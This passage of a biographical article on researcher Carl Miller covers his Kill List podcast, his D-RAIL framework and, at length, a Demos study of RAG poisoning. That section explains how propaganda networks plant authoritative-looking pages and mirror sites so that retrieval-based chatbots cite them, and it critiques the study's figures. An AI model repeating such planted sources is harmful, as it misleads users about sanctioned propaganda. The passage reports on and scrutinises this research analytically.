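Most of the people on the list were women, and abusive former partners had put most of them there, according to Podcast Review. Some of these men wanted to avoid an expensive divorce settlement, and others wanted to punish a woman for leaving. Miller had expected the list to involve drug deals and organised crime.

Many orders were part of what specialists call coercive control, a pattern of monitoring, threats and isolation that one partner uses to dominate the other. Ilg's wife had found GPS trackers on her car and received hundreds of messages from him before he ordered her kidnapping. Other orders had different motives. One man groomed a 14-year-old boy in New Jersey online and, after the boy told his parents, paid $20,000 to have him murdered.

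Neither Miller nor the review gives a percentage. Jealous partners may be easier to identify than other customers; Monteiro said they often gave themselves away, for instance by writing that a woman should return to her husband. That could inflate their share of the convictions, but not the number of women on the list. The finding is useful to police because a detective who treats an order only as cybercrime may overlook the stalking or threats that make it credible.

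### The podcast and its reception

The podcast company Wondery and the production company Novel released *Kill List* in 2024, with Miller as host and co-writer. Its two senior producers were Caroline Thornham, who worked on the investigation for nearly five years, and Tom Wright. The first six of its 18 episodes follow the attempts to warn people, and most of the others cover individual cases.

The podcast reached first place in Apple's podcast charts in six countries, according to Intelligence Squared's *Kill List*; Miller counts seven. The Guardian chose it as the best podcast of 2024, according to the conference organiser Thinking Digital. In 2025 it won Podcast of the Year and the gold award for true crime at the British Podcast Awards. Miller also lists an Edward R. Murrow Award and the Broadcasting Press Guild's prize for best podcast in *The Criminal Internet*, a page on his website.

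Miller and the two producers presented a live version in London in December 2024, with outtakes and previously untold stories. His TED talk, *Inside a dark web kill list*, appeared on the TED Talks Daily podcast in June 2025, and he and Monteiro spoke at DEF CON two months later. According to Miller's website, the TED talk has had more than 1.2 million plays and the DEF CON talk more than a million views.

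Chloe Walker, who reviewed the series for Podcast Review, found the story gripping but disliked Miller's narration. She thought he spent far too much of the early episodes on his own anxiety. This criticism is partly ethical, because the people in danger deserved the listener's attention more than he did.

On Darknet Diaries, Monteiro suggested that "vigilante" was the right word for the team. Miller disagreed, saying that they had been trying to get the police to step in and had handed over everything they did. He told Fox News that they would have chosen another way of keeping people safe if they could have thought of one that worked.

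That is a good defence of warning the targets, but it does not justify selling their stories as entertainment. Miller says he published the podcast because it may alert people to similar sites, but a short news report could have done that too. A better argument may be that the podcast presumably paid for the journalists who visited the targets. Monteiro, who has continued the work largely alone, says legal fees have made it hard to keep going.

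The fifteenth episode, "Spokane", is the hardest to defend. According to the episode notes in Wondery's *Kill List* (2024), the reporter Emily Shugerman spends hours on the phone with a perpetrator, apparently Ilg. Prosecutors had told the court that Ilg wanted a book or film deal. The interview may help listeners recognise a manipulative man, but it also gave him some of the attention he wanted.

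## Work on AI and present posts, 2023–2026

Miller began working on AI during the *Kill List* investigation. His 2023 series *Power Trip: The Age of AI* returned to how technology changes who holds power, the subject of *The Death of the Gods*. That year he told the Carnegie Council that power was concentrating and spreading out at once. AI fits that description, because a few companies train the leading models but anybody with a phone can use one. His website lists *Can AI Steal Your Vote?*, a film in Channel 4's current affairs series Dispatches, among his media work.

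In June 2025 Miller compared chatbots to cult leaders in an essay for UnHerd. The comparison is partly right, because a chatbot that agrees with a lonely person for hours can strengthen a delusion, as a guru can. But unlike a guru, who wants followers, a chatbot's developer may profit from long conversations without wanting anybody to lose touch with reality, so the problem is more like a dangerous product than a cult.

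In December 2025, Miller wrote an essay for UnHerd about AI as a hacker. He thought AI might end up favouring defenders, a more hopeful view than his reporting on ransomware would suggest. A software company can use AI to find and fix a flaw in its own code before release, which protects every customer. This helps a hospital less if it has old equipment and nobody to install the fix.

### D-RAIL

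D-RAIL stands for Directing Responses Against Illicit Influence Operations. Miller gives no date for it on his website, but it is the practical side of his earlier criticism of the focus on "disinformation". He wants governments and others to act against the infrastructure, funding and personnel of an operation, in four steps:

1. Set out the operation's chain of influence, meaning how it gets from its organisers to its audience.
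2. Develop activities that would break the chain.
3. Monitor and evaluate the results.
4. Learn from them and adapt.

The people doing this must also meet standards of competence and ethics throughout.

Burim, the Kosovo clickbait publisher, is a useful example, although he wanted money, not influence. Stopping his advertising payments from Google would have ended the business without any official having to rule on whether a story was true. Miller works this way because action against a specific operation has little effect on everyone else's speech, so a democracy can use it.

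The approach depends on knowing who is behind an operation, and Miller's own research on Wikipedia edits and #IStandWithPutin could not establish that. A government that guesses wrong will silence the people D-RAIL is supposed to leave alone.

A platform can remove an account that impersonates a journalist without knowing who paid for it, but sanctions and prosecutions require a name and evidence that will survive a challenge. Gathering that evidence can take months, and a false story may do its damage long before then.

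Chatbots may cite an organisation even when its origins are firmly established. In 2026, Miller found them citing the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which Yevgeny Prigozhin, the leader of Russia's Wagner mercenary group, founded in 2021, two years before his death. The foundation presents itself as a human rights charity, and both the US and the EU have sanctioned it.

### *GEO for Geopolitics* and RAG poisoning

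That finding comes from *GEO for Geopolitics*, a July 2026 Demos report by Miller, Perry and Devine. It concerns chatbots that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). These chatbots search the web for the user's question, select some of the pages they find and pass the text to a language model, which uses it to write the answer.

Miller (2026), in *AI Manipulation*, defines RAG poisoning as manipulating what models retrieve from the open internet in order to change their answers. The attacker publishes material that looks like a reliable source and that the search is likely to find. Unlike tampering with training data, this leaves the model itself unchanged.

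Companies already pay for a legal version of this, called generative engine optimisation (GEO), which aims to make their content more likely to appear in AI answers. Miller counts more than 50 firms in the business and cites a forecast that the market will grow from $1.01 billion in 2025 to over $17 billion in 2034, or about 37% a year. His co-author Hannah Perry said the work includes writing new material for models and editing what is already on Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia (Nilsson-Julien, 2026, *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, Euronews). Miller thinks these firms are developing skills that a state could easily use, though he does not accuse them of working for hostile states.

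### How Demos tested the models

The researchers chose 50 narratives from ten of the foundation's articles and wrote prompts about them in English, French and German. They gave the prompts to five models: OpenAI's GPT 4.1 Mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, xAI's Grok 4.20, Mistral Small 3.2 and a model from Anthropic. They collected 3,000 responses, or four from each model on each narrative in each language if the responses were evenly divided.

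| What the response did | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the claims uncritically as a legitimate part of the debate, or endorsed them | 16.6% | 498 |
| Dealt with the topic without warning that the source was sanctioned or illegitimate | 30.9% | 927 |
| Rejected or debunked the claims in some way | 52% | 1,560 |

All five models cited the foundation favourably at least once. When the researchers asked GPT 4.1 Mini about an allegation that Ukraine was sending processed human meat to military warehouses and shops, it cited one of the foundation's articles as evidence. Mistral's model supported a claim about President Zelenskyy's cryptocurrency mining, citing the foundation's supposed months-long investigation.

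These are serious failures, but Miller goes too far when he writes that 16.6% of responses "fulfilled the operation's objective". That objective is presumably to change what people believe, and Demos did not test any readers. The category also combines responses that treated a claim as debatable with responses that endorsed it, and endorsing a claim is much worse. Adding the first two rows does not show that nearly half the responses were propaganda, because a response in the second row may have given the claim no support.

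If the 3,000 responses were independent, the margin of error on 16.6% would be about 1.3 percentage points. The uncertainty is larger because all the responses are based on the same ten articles. One or two stories that the models handled especially badly could account for many of the 498.

Miller calls the five systems "frontier" models, but GPT 4.1 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small 3.2 are small, cheap ones. OpenAI told Euronews that it had retired its model, which was available only to developers and not in the public ChatGPT. Mistral also distinguished the raw model from its finished product, which has reasoning and context scanning built in. The results are therefore a poor guide to what users of those companies' main chatbots would have seen.

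### Leading questions and missing sources

*Haversack of RAG*, a hostile review on the blog flyingpenguin, objects that the Demos researchers asked leading questions about made-up stories and wrote every question themselves. Someone who had just seen a claim on social media that Ukraine puts dead soldiers in meat products might ask a chatbot about it, though few people would do so unprompted, and that person would particularly need a good answer.

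The prompts may therefore resemble questions that people do ask, but rarely. The 16.6% is a failure rate for questions about one organisation's propaganda, not for questions about Ukraine in general. Working out how many people the operation misled would also require knowing how often people ask such questions and whether they believe the answers.

Other researchers attribute such citations to "data voids", topics on which reliable outlets have published little or nothing. A newspaper has no reason to report that a village was not captured, so a search for the false story may return only what its inventors published. In a study described by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), researchers tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern with 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked narratives. They found little support for the theory that Russia was successfully "grooming"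 chatbots.

According to flyingpenguin, 5% of the answers in that study repeated the false claims. About 8% cited the pro-Kremlin sites, usually with a warning and almost always for stories that had appeared nowhere else. In an earlier test by the ratings company NewsGuard, 33% of answers repeated false claims, but NewsGuard had written its prompts so that a chatbot only had to agree with the falsehood in the question. The three studies used different models and stories, so their percentages are not directly comparable, but the wording of the questions evidently matters a great deal.

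The choice of topic also matters. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) tested models only on topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the contested or false claims in 70% of 128 answers and Mistral Large in 71%, though many of those answers named the source or added a warning. Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% of all its answers and Mistral in about 34%. Both models were newer than most of those Demos used, so the problem had not gone away.

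In the same test, researchers asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. It sometimes confirmed the capture and sometimes replied that there was no evidence of it.

Data voids and deliberate manipulation are compatible explanations, because a propagandist can create a void by inventing a story that nobody else has reason to cover. But data voids limit what Miller can conclude, because an operation that influences chatbots' answers about stories it invented may have no effect on their answers about the causes of the war, for which they have thousands of better sources.

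The best evidence that the problem extends further comes from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank with which Miller is affiliated. Its researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek questions in five European languages about the war. Almost a fifth of the responses cited sources attributed to the Russian state, and questions biased towards Russia produced more of these citations. However, such a citation may be appropriate when the question is about the Kremlin's views.

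Breaking news can also produce a data void, if only for a few hours. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, somebody posted a fake video accusing the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* links the video to Russia and reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated the video's false claims. Many voters had an ordinary reason to ask about Talarico that week, so this case is closer to what Miller fears than most of the Demos prompts are.

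### Whether the operation was aiming at AI

Miller and colleagues also argue that Russia set up the foundation's pages for machines to read. They found that 98% of the pages they audited let AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, extract unlimited text. The blogger at flyingpenguin replies that a standard plugin for the website software WordPress automatically adds the setting they relied on. The blogger found the same setting on Demos's own page announcing the report.

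The blogger is right that the setting is common. Linden's *BBC World Service launches research into global disinformation* (2026), an article on the television news site ATV Today, also has it. The 98% figure is therefore almost no evidence of intent unless the rate is much lower among ordinary websites.

Miller's other evidence is the foundation's style, which features invented chains of attribution, many statistics and few expressions of doubt. These could make a page look authoritative to a model, but they could also do so for a human reader, and the foundation began work before ChatGPT existed.

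The network of sites is more persuasive. The responses cited the operation's content through 437 different links, many of them to sites that repeated one another. Miller calls this "synthetic laundering" because it makes one source look like many, and a model may treat the repetition as independent confirmation. This is dangerous whether or not the organisers planned it with AI in mind.

flyingpenguin also objects that the models may have remembered the stories from training and not retrieved them. The links make retrieval likely in the responses that contained them, but memory may have helped. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) describes how researchers at the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab found pages from Pravda, a different pro-Kremlin network, in Common Crawl, a web archive that developers use for training. Asking the same questions with web search turned off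 would help to separate the two explanations. The difference matters in practice, because a company can block a website from its search results much more easily than it can remove a story from a trained model.

### Recommendations and responses

Miller and colleagues make recommendations to government, AI companies and civil society. They want Britain to treat the security of AI systems as part of protecting its information environment, and to disrupt hostile operations. According to flyingpenguin, they also call for blacklists of sources and for platform regulation to cover language models. The blogger points out that the report's funder, Will Perrin, helped design the duty of care behind Britain's Online Safety Act. Perrin's interest is a reason to examine the case for regulation carefully, but it did not affect what the models wrote.

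A blacklist fits D-RAIL well because it targets known operations and leaves opinions alone. It may not achieve much by itself. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers drawing on those sites fell from 30 of 34 to one. The list made no clear difference to whether the answers agreed with the claims, although the sample was too small to be conclusive. The same stories may have appeared on unlisted sites or in the model's training data.

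Google and xAI had not replied to Euronews when it published its report. OpenAI said it had teams working against covert influence operations, and a source familiar with Anthropic said Anthropic did too. Neither response explained why a model would cite a sanctioned organisation as a human rights group.

The British government has since announced a National Centre for Information Defence. Jennion, in *Disinformation Goes Local*, presents it as part of Prime Minister Andy Burnham's wider effort against Russian interference, so it should not be counted as a reply to Demos. The foreign affairs think tank Chatham House considers the centre vital but wants Britain to make better use of the resources it already has (*In the UK's fight against foreign disinformation*, 2026).

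### Global Signals

In October 2026 the BBC World Service launched *Global Signals*, a study of how its journalism affects what people see online in Russian and Arabic. Miller and CASM Technology worked on it with BBC Monitoring, which follows media around the world, and the BBC's Global Audiences team. They studied more than 100,000 posts by accounts already known for spreading disinformation and about 54,000 posts that mentioned the BBC. The posts came from 11 platforms and dated from February to May 2026.

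Linden reported that the researchers concluded the BBC influences online information by drawing attention to stories, giving context that helps people interpret events, and serving as a trusted source against false claims. They also found that it covered stories that local outlets and state media had left out. Arabic-speaking users regularly mentioned the BBC when discussing its journalism, but people in Russia, which blocks the BBC, often have to get around the restrictions to read it.

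The BBC had an interest in this result because the World Service needs to persuade the public and the government, which partly funds it, that it is worth the money. BBC staff also took part in the research, and the World Service's director, Fiona Crack, used the findings to argue for a strong online presence. The findings may still be right, but they need a comparison that could have turned out badly for the BBC, such as a test of whether Al Jazeera or Deutsche Welle had the same effects.

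The choice of posts also favours the BBC, because people who mention a broadcaster have already noticed it. The 54,000 mentions come to only about 450 a day across 11 platforms and two languages. Such posts can show people using BBC reports in an argument, but not how many others saw the reports or changed their minds.

The study's evidence on impersonation is stronger. The researchers found networks creating fake BBC personas and content in both languages, and the BBC can check whether a supposed journalist works for it. D-RAIL is well suited to fake accounts of this kind.

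### Posts in late 2026

Miller still worked with both organisations he helped to found. Demos published *GEO for Geopolitics* in July 2026, and CASM Technology did the BBC research announced that October. Some sources give his title at Demos as research director of CASM and others as senior fellow. Old biographies stay online for years, so these sources may simply date from different times. Nilsson-Julien called him the centre's co-founder, which is correct whichever title he held.

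RUSI lists him as a member of its State Threats Taskforce and a partner in CASM Technology. His biographies also list affiliations with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue and the research organisation RAND Europe. At King's College London he was first attached to the Policy Institute and later to the Department of War Studies. His master's degree is in war studies.
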